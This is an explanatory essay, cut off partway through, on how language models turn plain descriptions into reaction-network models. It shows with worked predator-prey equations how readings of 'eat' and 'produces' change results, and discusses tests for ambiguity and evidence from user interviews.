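# Ambiguous domain terms in instructions to language models: inconsistent readings and the case for asking the user

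## How a language model turns a description into a scientific model

A formal model describes a system in a language with exact rules, which a computer can run. Ecologists use formal models to track predators and their prey, and epidemiologists use them to project outbreaks. Writing a formal model requires some knowledge of the formal language, and in recent years researchers have tried to have language models do the writing. Language models are neural networks trained on text that produce their output one word-piece at a time. The scientist describes the system in plain English, and the language model returns a formal model to run.

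A language model can misinterpret the vocabulary in a description without anybody noticing. "Eat" in ecology and "produces" in biochemistry are domain terms, words with a special meaning in a field, and a formal model has to express that meaning as arithmetic. If foxes eat rabbits, the number of rabbits falls. The sentence doesn't specify whether the number of foxes rises, but a formal model must, so the language model's output settles the question. Each definite meaning of this kind is a reading of the term. The language model may give the same word different readings in different descriptions, and a formal model with the wrong reading can run as smoothly as one with the right reading. One proposed remedy is for the system to stop and ask the user. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of the formal models that scientists want and of how a language model produces them.

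### Reaction networks

Much of the work on this kind of translation uses reaction networks. The notation comes from chemistry, but it suits anything that one can sort into kinds and count. A network is a list of reactions, and each reaction states what it uses up, what results and how fast it goes. Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models*, introduce the notation with infection:

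S + I → 2I, with rate constant 0.1

S stands for people who can catch the disease and I for people who have it. The left side lists the reactants, which the reaction removes, and the right side lists the products, which it adds. Each time the reaction occurs, it removes one S and one I and adds two I's, so a town with 99 susceptible people and 1 infected person then has 98 and 2. I appears on both sides because a person who infects someone else stays infected. Anything that takes part in a reaction and survives it is written this way.

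Under the rule of mass action, the usual convention, the speed of a reaction like this one is its rate constant multiplied by the count of each reactant, here 0.1 · S · I. Infection requires a susceptible person to meet an infected one, and S · I is the number of pairs that could meet. The reaction fires about 9.9 times per unit of time with 99 susceptible people and 1 infected, and about 250 times with 50 of each, although the town's population is the same.

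Two differential equations follow from this. Each firing changes S by 0 − 1 = −1 and I by 2 − 1 = +1 (the number on the right minus the number on the left). Multiplying each change by the speed gives

dS/dt = −0.1 · S · I

dI/dt = +0.1 · S · I

The two equations add up to zero, so the reaction moves people from one group to the other and the total population stays the same. A second reaction for recovery, I → R with rate constant β, would subtract β · I from the second equation and leave the first unchanged. For each kind of thing in a larger network, one likewise multiplies its net change in each reaction by that reaction's speed and adds up the results. A computer can also simulate the same network with single reactions occurring at random moments, at those average speeds.

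The coefficient 2 makes the number of infected people grow. With a plain I on the right, the net change in I would be 1 − 1 = 0. Susceptible people would disappear from the town, the number of infected people would stay at one, and the simulation would finish without an error message.

### How the text comes out

A language model receives its input, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are word-pieces from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every token on that list as a possible continuation. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, the program draws one token accordingly and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. The formula has one adjustable number, the temperature t:

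probability of a token = exp(score / t) ÷ (the sum of exp(score / t) over all tokens)

Suppose the text so far ends in "S + I ->" and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, "2" with a score of 3 and "I" with a score of 2 (scores invented for illustration). At temperature 1, "2" has a probability of 73% and "I" has 27%, so roughly one run in four would produce the town with the lone patient. The probability of "2" rises above 99% at temperature 0.2 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program takes the token with the highest score.

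A low temperature therefore makes repeated runs of one prompt agree or nearly agree. It does much less to keep the reading of a word consistent across different prompts, because the scores depend on all the preceding text. "Eat" can lead to different scores in a paragraph about wolves than in one about plankton, so even at temperature 0 the model may give one answer for the wolves and a different one for the plankton every time.

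There are two common ways to prepare a language model for a job like this. One is to put worked examples into the prompt, before the description to be translated. The examples affect the scores only while they are in the prompt, and they take up space. 70 of the Rostock group's examples come to 9,279 tokens, more than the 8,192 that their small language model could accept at once. The other way is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples and permanently changes the network's internal numbers, called weights.

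Changing all the weights takes a lot of memory, so Kreikemeyer and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which needs less. It leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction as the product of two narrow tables, A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of width 8 hold 65,536 in total. At that width, the group trained about 21 million numbers in a network of 7.3 billion.

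### The Rostock system

The formal language that Kreikemeyer and colleagues, at the University of Rostock, chose as their target is tiny. A reaction has a left side, an arrow, a right side, the sign @ and a rate. Either side may be empty, and the rate is a number or, where the description gives none, a placeholder such as k0. In their example, a chain reaction runs from A to B over C, and "B decays with rate 4.2". The correct translation is

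```
A -> C @ k0;
C -> B @ k1;
B -> @ 4.2;
```

The right side of the last line is empty because decay leaves nothing behind. The language has no syntax for starting counts or for speeds that need more than one constant.

No suitable collection of descriptions with matching networks existed, so the group generated one. Because ChatGPT was too unreliable at generating complete pairs, they had it draft sentence templates instead, which they filtered and extended by hand to 370, covering systems biology, ecology and epidemiology. Their generator picks a field, two to four kinds of event and three to five names, writes down the reactions that those events imply, and then fills in templates to produce an English description. The results need not be realistic, since the aim was to teach the model to translate descriptions into networks and leave the biology to the user.

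This procedure fixes the meaning of a domain term before any sentence exists. When two animals mate, both parents remain and one pup is added. "Fox feed on Rat" becomes Rat + Fox -> Fox, which removes the rat and leaves the number of foxes unchanged. Predation in the training data does not produce a second fox, though an ecologist might well want it to.

The group made 800 pairs for training and 200 for testing, with different sentence templates in each set, so the test used unfamiliar wording for familiar kinds of event. A program scored each answer by extracting its reactions and looking among them for a match to every reaction in the reference network. Reactants, products, coefficients and any numerical rates had to agree. Capitalization and the order of the species did not matter, and an unnamed rate only had to start with "k". If any reference reaction had no match, the whole answer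 was marked wrong. As the group describe it, the program did not check the answer's reactions against the reference in turn, so an answer with an extra reaction could apparently still pass.

| Language model | Preparation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned on the 800 pairs | 84.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 examples in the prompt | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 examples in the prompt | 75.5% |
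| GPT-4o | 30 examples in the prompt | 99% |

The figure for the fine-tuned Mistral is probably slightly too high, because the group trained 54 versions (18 settings, three runs each), tried them all on the 200 test pairs and kept the best. The three runs with that version's settings averaged 79%. Even so, fine-tuning clearly improved this small language model far more than examples did.

GPT-4o's path to 99% is more relevant to word meanings. With five examples it scored 86% overall, with 95% in ecology and epidemiology but 68% in systems biology, which had only one of the five examples. The gap seems more likely to come from unfamiliarity with the group's conventions for writing biochemistry down, which further examples supplied, than from weaker knowledge of biochemistry. With a prompt containing a short table of conversion rules and two worked examples, it scored 95.2% on the 62 biochemical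 test items.

So the 99% measures agreement with the people who wrote the templates. The test doesn't include users who might have meant something else by "feed on". When five scientists later tried the fine-tuned Mistral on their own systems, it could not derive S + I → 2I from a plain description of infection, which its training sentences had not covered in that form. *Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Hounat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models of chemical reactors: fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B considerably, but it did worse than GPT-4o on scenarios that were not in its training data.

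Enforcing the grammar did not help with meaning either. The Rostock group tried a decoder that discards every token the grammar forbids at that point. Accuracy often fell slightly, and most of the added errors seemed to be errors of meaning, such as swapped reactants and products.

### Newer language models

The group used 2024 versions of Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, and language models have improved enormously since. No one seems to have published a rerun of the Rostock test with a current model. The literature was already thin. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of 22 studies in a neighbouring field, found only one that focused mainly on generating model code.

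The nearest recent equivalent comes from epidemiology. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a plain description of a new respiratory virus in Italy and four vaccination strategies to compare. The language model worked as an agent, operating an epidemic software library that runs from a short configuration file. In each of four runs it chose the same structure, with compartments for susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered, vaccinated and hospitalised people. It also correctly derived the transmission rate from the stated reproduction number.

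The runs differed where the prompt was vague. Gozzi and colleagues deliberately used the terms "low" and "high" for the vaccination rate, and the values assigned to them differed from run to run, though the low rate was always below the high one. In the run that they print in full, the low rate was 0.001 per day, and hospital occupancy peaked at about 81,000 beds, against a capacity of 55,000. The high rate was 0.01 per day, and occupancy peaked near 3,200. A higher value for "low" might have changed the conclusion that a slow rollout overwhelms the hospitals.

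The agreement on structure is encouraging, but the agent's instructions included a guide to translating ordinary descriptions of disease into compartments and transitions. Gozzi and colleagues wrote the guide because they consider this translation the hardest step in specifying a scenario. The prompt also contains an ambiguous phrase. It describes a vaccine that "reduces transmission" by about 85%, which could mean that vaccinated people catch the disease less easily or that they pass it on less. The paper's summary of the assumptions uses the first reading, and the runs modelled vaccinated people who could still become infected. The library's ready-made vaccination module, which has a single efficacy parameter, may have determined this reading. Four runs of one case cannot show how often such a phrase would lead to errors, and Gozzi and colleagues say that measuring correctness still requires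 a shared benchmark.

Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, also do not have the language model write the final code. They note that generating code directly can give materially different implementations from the same request. In their system, language models turn a diagram of a queue into text and then into structured data, which a person can inspect, and fixed rules then turn the data into code. On eight diagrams, the results were statistically indistinguishable from hand-coded and analytical benchmarks. The fixed rules remove variation only from the last step, so a misreading in the structured data would carry over into the simulation.

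A harder task shows how often a model can run and still be wrong. Zardo, Lauria and Tomasoni (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for automated systems biology model replication*, had six language models rebuild the formal models in 75 published articles. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, produced something executable 97% of the time but matched the published results for only 34.5% of the formal models, even though a match required only one simulated curve within a factor of two on average. Lower temperature and tighter sampling improved results by 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Misread words may not be the main cause of the failures, because articles leave out a lot of information. Without the supplementary materials, the average success rate across the language models fell from 23.3% to 8.7%.

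### Translating and recalling

A language model that rebuilds a scientific model from an incomplete article partly translates the text and partly recalls what it leaves out. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues tested recall almost in isolation by giving GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lists of genes without describing how the genes interact. The language models recovered 24 to 65% of the reactions in three hand-built signalling networks, and 64 to 91% of those in the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*.

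Those scores are weak evidence of how well the same language models would translate a description. In recall, the language model has to supply the biology, and evaluators check its answer against the literature. In translation, the user supplies the biology, and the right answer is the network the user had in mind, including any simplification the literature would not support. Knowing more about foxes would help a language model guess what an ecologist probably means by "foxes eat rabbits", but the ecologist may still want a model in which the foxes never breed.

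## What "eat" and "produces" can mean in a model

Suppose an ecologist describes a pasture to a language model. Sheep breed, wolves eat sheep, and wolves die. The ecologist gives a rate constant for each process (1 for sheep births, 0.1 for eating, 0.5 for wolf deaths) and starts with 5 sheep and 20 wolves, numbers that suit arithmetic better than farming. Breeding and dying are easy to write as reactions: sheep → 2 sheep, and wolf → nothing. For "wolves eat sheep" there are at least three candidates:

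A: sheep + wolf → wolf

B: sheep + wolf → 2 wolves

C: sheep + wolf → sheep + 2 wolves

Reading A removes a sheep and leaves the number of wolves unchanged. Reading B turns the sheep into a second wolf. Reading C adds a wolf without removing the sheep. Kreikemeyer and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral wrote all three when scientists described predators and prey to it.

### Three versions of one pasture

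Each of these reactions needs a wolf to meet a sheep, so under mass action they all run at the same speed, 0.1 · S · W, where S is the number of sheep and W the number of wolves. They differ only in what a meeting changes. Reading A gives

dS/dt = S − 0.1 · S · W

dW/dt = −0.5 · W

The second equation doesn't contain S, so the wolves die at the same rate however many sheep there are, and their number falls as 20 · e^(−0.5t). The sheep decline as long as there are more than 10 wolves, because 0.1 · W is then larger than the birth rate of 1. That lasts until t = 2 · ln 2, or about 1.39. Solving the first equation with this W gives S = 5 · exp(t − 4 · (1 − e^(−0.5t))), so the flock falls to a minimum of about 2.7 sheep, 54% of its starting size. It is back at 5 by time 3.2 and then grows without limit.

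Reading B keeps the equation for the sheep and changes the one for the wolves:

dW/dt = 0.1 · S · W − 0.5 · W

Now the wolves depend on their food. The wolf population holds steady when there are 5 sheep, where 0.1 · S equals the wolves' death rate, and the sheep population holds steady when there are 10 wolves. The pasture starts with 5 sheep and 20 wolves, so the populations cycle. The sheep crash, the wolves starve, the sheep recover, the wolves recover after them, and both populations return to their starting values after about 9.6 units of time. The quantity 0.1 · S − 0.5 · ln S + 0.1 · W − ln W stays constant throughout the cycle, which limits the sheep to between 1.3 and 12.7 and the wolves to between 4.1 and 20.

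Under reading C, being eaten does not reduce the number of sheep, so dS/dt = S and the flock grows as 5 · e^t. The wolves follow the same equation as under B, but with this flock their number grows as a double exponential, 20 · exp(0.5 · (e^t − 1) − 0.5t).

| Time | Reading A (sheep / wolves) | Reading B (sheep / wolves) | Reading C (sheep / wolves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
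| 3 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 1.3 / 8.3 | 100 / 62,000 |
| 5 | 19 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 4.5 | 742 / about 10^32 |
| 10 | 2,070 / 0.13 | 3.3 / 19 | 110,000 / too large to store |

Anyone who looks at the output of reading C can see that it is wrong, because at about time 7.3 the number of wolves exceeds the largest value a standard 64-bit variable can hold. Readings A and B give believable curves for a while, so a user with no firm expectation of the result would have little reason to suspect either.

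Readings A and B also lead to opposite advice. Suppose better grass doubles the sheep's birth rate to 2. Under A, the flock grows from the first moment and there are more sheep at every later time. Under B, the break-even point moves to 20 wolves and stays at 5 sheep. This pasture starts at that point, so neither population changes. The better grass supports twice as many wolves but no more sheep.

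This odd property is part of what made reading B famous. Its equations are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who derived them independently in the 1920s. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War, when there was less fishing. In the equations, a change that helps the prey breed ends up supporting more predators.

Many modellers therefore write B without much thought. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) introduces it using foxes and rabbits, as R + F → 2F. In *Stochastic spatial Lotka-Volterra predator-prey models* (2024), each successful encounter replaces a prey animal with a predator. *Stochastic quasi-cycles as a simple explanation for the time evolution* (2024), a study of a marine reserve, uses the same reaction in a simplified illustration and explicitly states the assumption that every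 act of predation leads to the birth of a predator.

How visible the choice is in the results also depends on the kind of simulation. If reactions happen at random moments and animals are counted in whole numbers, a flock that falls to one or two sheep can easily die out, so the populations under B would probably stop cycling before long. If the sheep die out first, the wolves follow. If the wolves die out first, the sheep grow without limit, as they do under A. The two readings could therefore look alike in a single random run.

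The effect of the choice of reaction also depends on how the model treats space, so a choice that ruins one study might be harmless in another. *Non-equilibrium relaxation in a stochastic lattice Lotka-Volterra model* (2015) acknowledges that treating eating and breeding as separate processes would be more realistic. Separating them changes the behaviour a lot in equations like the ones above, where any wolf can meet any sheep, but on a grid where animals interact with their neighbours, the simplified and more realistic versions behave in qualitatively the same way.

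### Cubs cost more than one sheep

No real wolf turns a single sheep into a cub. Ecologists call the number of new predators per prey animal the conversion efficiency, and it is usually well below one. Suppose it takes ten sheep to make one wolf. One might be tempted to write 10 sheep + wolf → 2 wolves, but under mass action that would need ten sheep and a wolf to meet at once, and the speed would depend on the tenth power of S. No single reaction with whole-number coefficients and a constant rate does the job. Two reactions do:

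sheep + wolf → wolf, with rate constant 0.09

sheep + wolf → 2 wolves, with rate constant 0.01

Together they remove sheep at 0.1 · S · W, as before, and add wolves at a tenth of that rate. This is a nine-to-one mixture of readings A and B, but its behavior doesn't fall between theirs. The populations still cycle, but around 50 sheep and 10 wolves. From the same start, the flock swings between about 2.6 and 226 sheep, whereas under B alone it never passed 13.

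Wolves also get full, but under mass action a wolf among 1,000 sheep eats 200 times as fast as a wolf among 5. The ecologist C. S. Holling studied how intake depends on the supply of food by having people pick up discs from a board. A predator's functional response is the relation between the density of prey and the amount that one predator eats. In Holling's type I, this relation is a straight line, as in mass action, at least up to some maximum. In type II, intake rises and then levels off. In type III, it rises slowly at first, then more steeply, and then levels off.

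Type II follows from a simple budget of time. Let a wolf take a time h to deal with each sheep that it catches. If it eats N sheep in a period T, it has T − h · N left for hunting. While hunting it catches sheep at the rate a · S, so N = a · S · (T − h · N), and therefore

sheep eaten per wolf and unit of time = a · S ÷ (1 + a · h · S)

With a = 0.1 and h = 1, a wolf eats 0.33 sheep per unit of time instead of 0.5 when there are 5 sheep, and 0.99 instead of 100 when there are 1,000. The rate stays below 1 ÷ h however many sheep there are.

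Putting this into reading B removes the cycle. From the usual start, the sheep dip to about 3.5 and the wolves to about 8, and then both grow without limit. Each wolf can eat at most one sheep per unit of time, so the wolf population grows at a rate of at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A large flock grows at a rate of nearly 1, so once the flock is large enough, the wolves can never catch up.

A reaction whose speed is one constant times the counts can't express this levelling-off. One solution is to allow a formula as the rate, but the Rostock group's small formal language does not. Another is to split the wolves into hungry and full ones. A hungry wolf eats a sheep and becomes full, and a full wolf later becomes two hungry ones. Both reactions need only a constant as the rate, and together they come close to Holling's formula if digestion is quick compared with everything else.

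Biochemists face the same choice with enzymes, which also have a limit on how fast they can work. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017) describes INDRA, a program that turns plain English sentences about molecules into runnable models. INDRA predates today's language models and uses an older kind of language software. In one example sentence, the protein MAP2K1 "phosphorylates" another, MAPK1, meaning that it attaches a phosphate group to it. INDRA can turn that verb into four schemes. The simplest has one reaction and one unknown constant, and puts no limit on how fast the enzyme can work. The most detailed has three reaction rules and five constants. Gyori and colleagues don't consider the most detailed scheme best for every purpose, because each additional constant makes it harder to determine the constants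 from data. They leave the choice to the user.

### "A produces B"

Production verbs cause a similar problem with less drama. Let A and B now stand for two substances instead of readings. There are 100 units of A and none of B, and the description is "A produces B at a rate of 0.1". Three reactions are plausible:

| Reaction | B at time 1 | B at time 10 | B at time 50 | A left at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
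| → B | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| A → A + B | 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| A → B | 9.5 | 63 | 99 | 37 |

With → B, B forms without a reactant at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time, regardless of A. With A → A + B, A makes B without being used up, so B forms at a constant rate of 0.1 · 100 = 10. With A → B, each unit of A becomes a unit of B, so A shrinks as 100 · e^(−0.1t) and the amount of B equals the amount of A lost, 100 · (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

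The last two reactions give results that differ by about 5% at time 1, which a user could easily overlook on a graph, but by a factor of five at time 50. A short trial run is therefore a poor way to check whether the producer survives.

The reaction → B looks plainly wrong here partly because of its rate constant. If the scientist meant 0.1 per unit of A, the constant for → B should have been 10, and the results would then match those of A → A + B exactly, as long as the amount of A stays at 100. If something else removes A, the reaction A → A + B stops producing B, but → B continues to produce it.

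All of these conventions turn up in the Rostock group's material. The group gave GPT-4o a table of conversion rules, adapted from an earlier tool called KinModGPT, that translates "X is produced" as → X, which is reasonable because the phrase mentions no producer. One of KinModGPT's own test cases, a three-step metabolic pathway, needs M1 → G1 + M1, which keeps M1. The fine-tuned Mistral wrote M1 → G1, which uses up M1, and did the same in both of the parallel reactions. The reference answer isn't uniform either. It keeps M1 when M1 leads to G1, but uses up G1 when G1 leads to E1. In this well-known test pathway, G1 is the messenger RNA for the enzyme E1, and a cell normally reads each messenger RNA many times.

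### Ambiguity and its neighbours

In *On Ambiguity*, Bergstra and Tucker (2026) recommend starting with a list like the ones above. They work through the word "fraction", which can mean an expression or a number. The expression 4/6 has an even denominator, but it makes little sense to say that of the number 4/6, which is the same number as 2/3. They give each definable meaning its own name, then replace the loose term with the precise one and check what changes in the text. For "eat" and "produces", the precise terms are the reactions, and the changes show up in the curves.

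Such a list shows that a term has more than one reading, but not why. Linguists and philosophers distinguish several sources of ambiguity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) covers most of them.

**Lexical ambiguity** means that one word has two or more meanings. The meanings may be unrelated, as with "bat" the animal and "bat" the club, or related, which many linguists call polysemy. For example, a "healthy" dog has good health, while a "healthy" diet promotes it. Both kinds are common in scientific descriptions. In a model of tissue laid out on a grid, a "cell" may be a living cell or a square of the grid. In "the fish grow", the fish may get bigger or more numerous, and the two meanings require different reactions in the model.

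A sentence can also be ambiguous when every word in it is clear. A stock example is "The chicken is ready to eat," which can mean that the chicken is about to eat or is ready to be eaten. A model would represent the chicken as the eater in the first reading and as the food in the second.

**Vagueness** is the lack of a sharp boundary in a single meaning. "Bald" has one meaning, but some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Such borderline cases are the usual mark of vagueness. "Wolves sometimes eat sheep" is vague about the rate, as were the "low" and "high" vaccination rates that Gozzi and colleagues left to their agent. A number or a range would clarify "low", but a list of meanings wouldn't.

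**Underspecification** is the absence of a detail that the formal model needs, even though the words are clear. If someone with three sisters says they are visiting "one of my sisters", the listener understands every word but doesn't know which sister they mean. "Aunt" is also underspecified, because it can mean a sister of either parent. Linguists often call this generality, though some call it "vagueness".

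**Unclear reference** arises when a word such as "it" or "him" can refer to more than one thing. One scientist in the Rostock interviews described a protein C that attaches to a receptor R, "but only if it is bound to ligand L". The reaction requires L to be already bound to the receptor if "it" means the receptor, or to C if "it" means the protein. Kreikemeyer and colleagues report that their language model had trouble with this sentence.

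The word "itself" can mislead just as easily. Gyori and colleagues used their system, INDRA, to model p53, a protein whose activity rises and falls in waves after certain kinds of DNA damage. Their description included the sentence "ATM phosphorylates itself", where ATM is a protein that senses the damage. INDRA built a valid set of reactions from it, but the model never produced waves, whatever constants they tried. The waves appeared when the sentence was changed to "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule".

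In outline, the first sentence gives ATM → active ATM, and the second gives ATM + active ATM → 2 active ATM, which has the same form as infection. A biologist could well use "itself" for both, because ATM can mean the individual molecule or the kind of molecule. In their commentary on INDRA, *Natural language processing*, Haggerty and Purvis (2017) admit that the precise version might be awkward during a coffee break.

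### Testing the two verbs

The tests for ambiguity go back largely to a 1975 paper by the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock. The simplest test is to affirm and deny a word of the same thing in one sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" sounds strange, but it can be true of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true of anyone, so "aunt" has a single meaning that doesn't specify the mother's or father's side of the family. *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) calls this the best-known test and discusses its limits.

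A related test uses the word once for two things. "The colours are light" and "the feathers are light" are both fine, but "the colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a pun, because one "light" has to do two jobs. Aristotle had a third test, which is to look for one definition that covers all the uses. An uncle is a brother of someone who has a child, and that takes care of both sides of the family. (Listing the meanings with "or" between them doesn't count as a definition.)

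By all of these tests, "eat", like "aunt", has a single meaning, and that meaning doesn't specify whether eating leads to births. "The wolves eat sheep but they don't eat sheep" is a contradiction, even with "because they have no cubs" added. "Wolves and tourists eat sheep" is an ordinary sentence, although in an ecologist's model only the wolves would multiply as a result. One definition, roughly "to take in as food", covers wolves whether or not they breed as a result of eating.

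"Produce" comes out the same way. Cows and rotting plants produce methane. The cow is still there afterwards and the plant matter isn't, yet nobody hears a pun. The verb means something like "bring into existence" and leaves the fate of the producer open. (It can also mean "present", as in producing a ticket, but that is unlikely to confuse anyone in biochemistry.)

The tests are not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they work poorly when one meaning contains the other. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one, and since every male dog is a dog in both senses, it is hard to hear two senses. The test sentences therefore wouldn't rule out that ecologists have a narrow technical sense of "eat", in which the eater multiplies, alongside the everyday one.

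Modellers' wording is better evidence against the reading that "eat" includes reproduction. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* says of its fox reaction that the predator consumes prey and reproduces. *Stochastic quasi-cycles as a simple explanation for the time evolution* labels the same reaction "A predator eats a prey, and a new predator is born". Both mention the birth separately, which would be unnecessary if "eat" already included it. Ecologists also name the two separately. The functional response describes how much each predator eats, and the numerical response, a term M. E. Solomon coined in 1949, describes how the number of predators changes with the supply of prey.

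So the difference between readings A and B is most likely a missing detail. Reading A still isn't the literal translation, even though it adds nothing visible. In a reaction network, a wolf on each side of the arrow means that eating leaves the number of wolves unchanged, which the English sentence doesn't specify. A finished reaction can't have blanks, so INDRA first uses an intermediate format in which any detail missing from the text can stay blank until the program assembles the model.

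Reading C contradicts "wolves eat sheep" rather than filling a gap in it, since a sheep that a wolf has eaten is no longer on the pasture. The same form could be right for "ticks feed on deer" or "sheep eat grass", where the deer or the plant usually survives and the model counts whole deer or whole plants. Similarly, → B ignores part of "A produces B", because it gives A no role. It fits "B is produced", or a system in which the amount of A never changes.

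Sentences with "eat" can also be ambiguous about whether they describe a habit or a single event. "Dinosaurs ate kelp" can mean that kelp was their usual food or that some dinosaurs once ate it. If "The wolves ate the sheep" describes a habit, the model needs a reaction; if it describes a single event, the model needs a lower starting count of sheep.

### Questions about wolves instead of words

The system lacks a fact about the pasture, so asking the ecologist what "eat" means probably wouldn't help. It could instead ask whether eating sheep leads to more wolves and, if so, how many sheep it takes to add one wolf. For "A produces B", the system could ask whether A disappears as B forms.

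The wording of a question affects which answers a user can give and how much of the description each answer applies to. If the question offers only readings A and B, an ecologist who has ten sheep per wolf in mind cannot say so. The ecologist would probably pick B and get a flock that peaks at 13 sheep instead of 226. A user's explanation that "cell" means a square of the grid should hold for the whole description, but an answer about wolves does not apply to the tourists in the next sentence, although the verb is the same.

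The user may not know some of the details. An ecologist can know that wolves breed better when they eat well without knowing the conversion efficiency, which may be what the study is meant to estimate. The language model should then leave a placeholder for the number, since discussing what "eat" means would not supply it.

A system is still at fault if it fills the gap badly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat is cooked. A diner who gets it raw will complain that this isn't what they meant, but a butcher's customer won't. The words are equally clear in both places, and the setting determines whether the meat should be cooked.

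Bergstra and Tucker call an ambiguity rigid when a term has one fixed meaning within each community but different meanings across communities. Modelling communities seem to differ in a similar way over the details they leave unstated. In the Rostock group's training sentences, eating never adds a predator, whereas in a course on Lotka and Volterra it always does. People used to either convention may not notice that there is anything to specify.

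The ecologist's description of the pasture includes wolf deaths but no wolf births, so some version of reading B is the better guess. Under reading A, the wolves would die out at the same pace however many sheep there were, and few ecologists would build such a model. If the description had also said "wolves breed at a rate of 0.5", reading A would have been the natural choice, and B would have counted wolf births twice.

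## When a change of reading is a fault

A language model is working correctly when it switches from reading B (the sheep becomes a second wolf) to reading A (the number of wolves stays the same) because a description gives wolves a separate birth rate. This is context sensitivity, a change of reading justified by a relevant difference in the surrounding text. If the model makes the same switch because the user mentioned the sheep before the wolves, the change is an inconsistency, since that order is irrelevant.

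A reading can also be consistent and wrong. If a language model always writes the simulation so that sheep stay alive after wolves eat them, its reading is consistent, but the simulation is useless for modelling wolves. We therefore have to compare each reading with the description as well as with the other readings.

### A test for inconsistency

To test whether a change of reading is a fault, one can hold the relevant facts fixed, vary everything else and see whether the reading changes. The pasture description (sheep breed, wolves eat sheep, wolves die) can serve as an example, where reading B is the better guess.

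| Change to the description | Expected reading of "eat" |
|---|---|
| "Sheep are what wolves eat" replaces "wolves eat sheep" | B, as before |
| The wolf deaths come first | B, as before |
| An earlier conversation dealt with ticks on deer | B, as before |
| The program uses a new random seed, the number that starts its random draws | B, as before |
| The user adds "wolves breed at a rate of 0.5" | A |
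| The user adds "it takes ten sheep to raise a cub" | a mixture of A and B |

A change of reading is an inconsistency if only the wording, order, earlier conversation or seed has changed. The two added sentences test for the opposite fault, which is keeping the same reading when new information should change it. For example, a language model that writes B for every predator would look consistent until the user gave a separate birth rate.

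The hard part is deciding which facts are relevant. In most models of this kind, replacing wolves with foxes changes only the name, but replacing them with tourists or ticks changes more than that. Someone who knows the subject has to list the changes, and two ecologists might disagree about some of them.

Two wordings can also give different readings by chance, so each needs several runs. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which deals with turning engineering requirements into logical formulas, has a simple measure for this. It runs each requirement five times, sorts the outputs into groups with the same meaning and counts the pairs of runs that agree:

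agreement = (the sum of nₖ · (nₖ − 1) over all groups) ÷ (n · (n − 1))

Here n is the number of runs and nₖ the number in group k. If four of five runs give B and one gives A, the agreement is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. If three give B and two give A, it is 0.4.

One can then pair runs of one wording with runs of the other and count how often they agree. If they agree about as often as two runs of the same wording do, chance can explain the differences. If one wording gives B five times and the other gives A five times, the wording is almost certainly responsible.

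The test has to compare meanings, because "wolf + sheep → wolf + wolf" and "sheep + wolf → 2 wolves" are the same reaction. For reaction networks, a short program can do this by comparing coefficients, so the test would be easy to run.

### The Rostock interviews

Nobody ran such a test in the Rostock interviews. The interviews matter because they seem to be the only published record of a language model interpreting "eat" in several ways in scientists' own descriptions.

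Kreikemeyer and colleagues interviewed five scientists, whom they label P1 to P5. Their modelling experience varied, but all knew reaction networks at least vaguely. About a week beforehand, they received a list of the system's limitations and were asked to prepare two descriptions: a simple one with up to three kinds of things and one or two interactions, and a more complex one with three to five kinds and four or five interactions. In supervised sessions of about an hour, they typed these into a command line connected to the fine-tuned Mistral and commented as they went. The supervisor took notes but did not record video.

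The simple models went moderately well. P4, who described a molecule binding to a receptor, got the expected network at once, including a reversible binding that the training had not covered. P1 modelled eggs and larvae and had trouble only with starting counts, which the formal language can't express. The group judged P5's model of hunters and prey correct, with slight deviations. P2, who modelled wolves and sheep, and P3, who modelled an infection, got unsatisfactory results. Of the complex models, only P1's came out as expected, and by then P1 had adapted the wording to what had worked before.

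P2 wrote that a wolf hunts down a sheep "and reproduces afterwards". The output was Sheep + Wolf → Wolf, which matches reading A and omits the second half of the clause. This is clearly an error, and it comes from the training data, which always translated hunting that way. When P2 changed the clause to "reproduces to two wolfs afterwards", the output matched reading B.

P2's sentence about breeding, "A sheep multiplies to two sheeps", gave 2 Sheep → Sheep + Sheep, in which the flock never grows. With "a single sheep" instead of "a sheep", the output was the correct Sheep → 2 Sheep. The two phrases state the same fact, so this looks like an inconsistency, though not a clean case, because P2 changed both sentences at once and had tried another correction in between.

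### Each "eat" in P5's descriptions

P5 used the verb in both descriptions. In the simple one, prey reproduce, hunters reproduce by eating prey, and hunters die. The language model returned four reactions:

```
prey -> prey + prey @ k0;
 -> prey @ k1;
hunter + prey -> hunter + hunter + prey @ k2;
hunter -> @ d;
```

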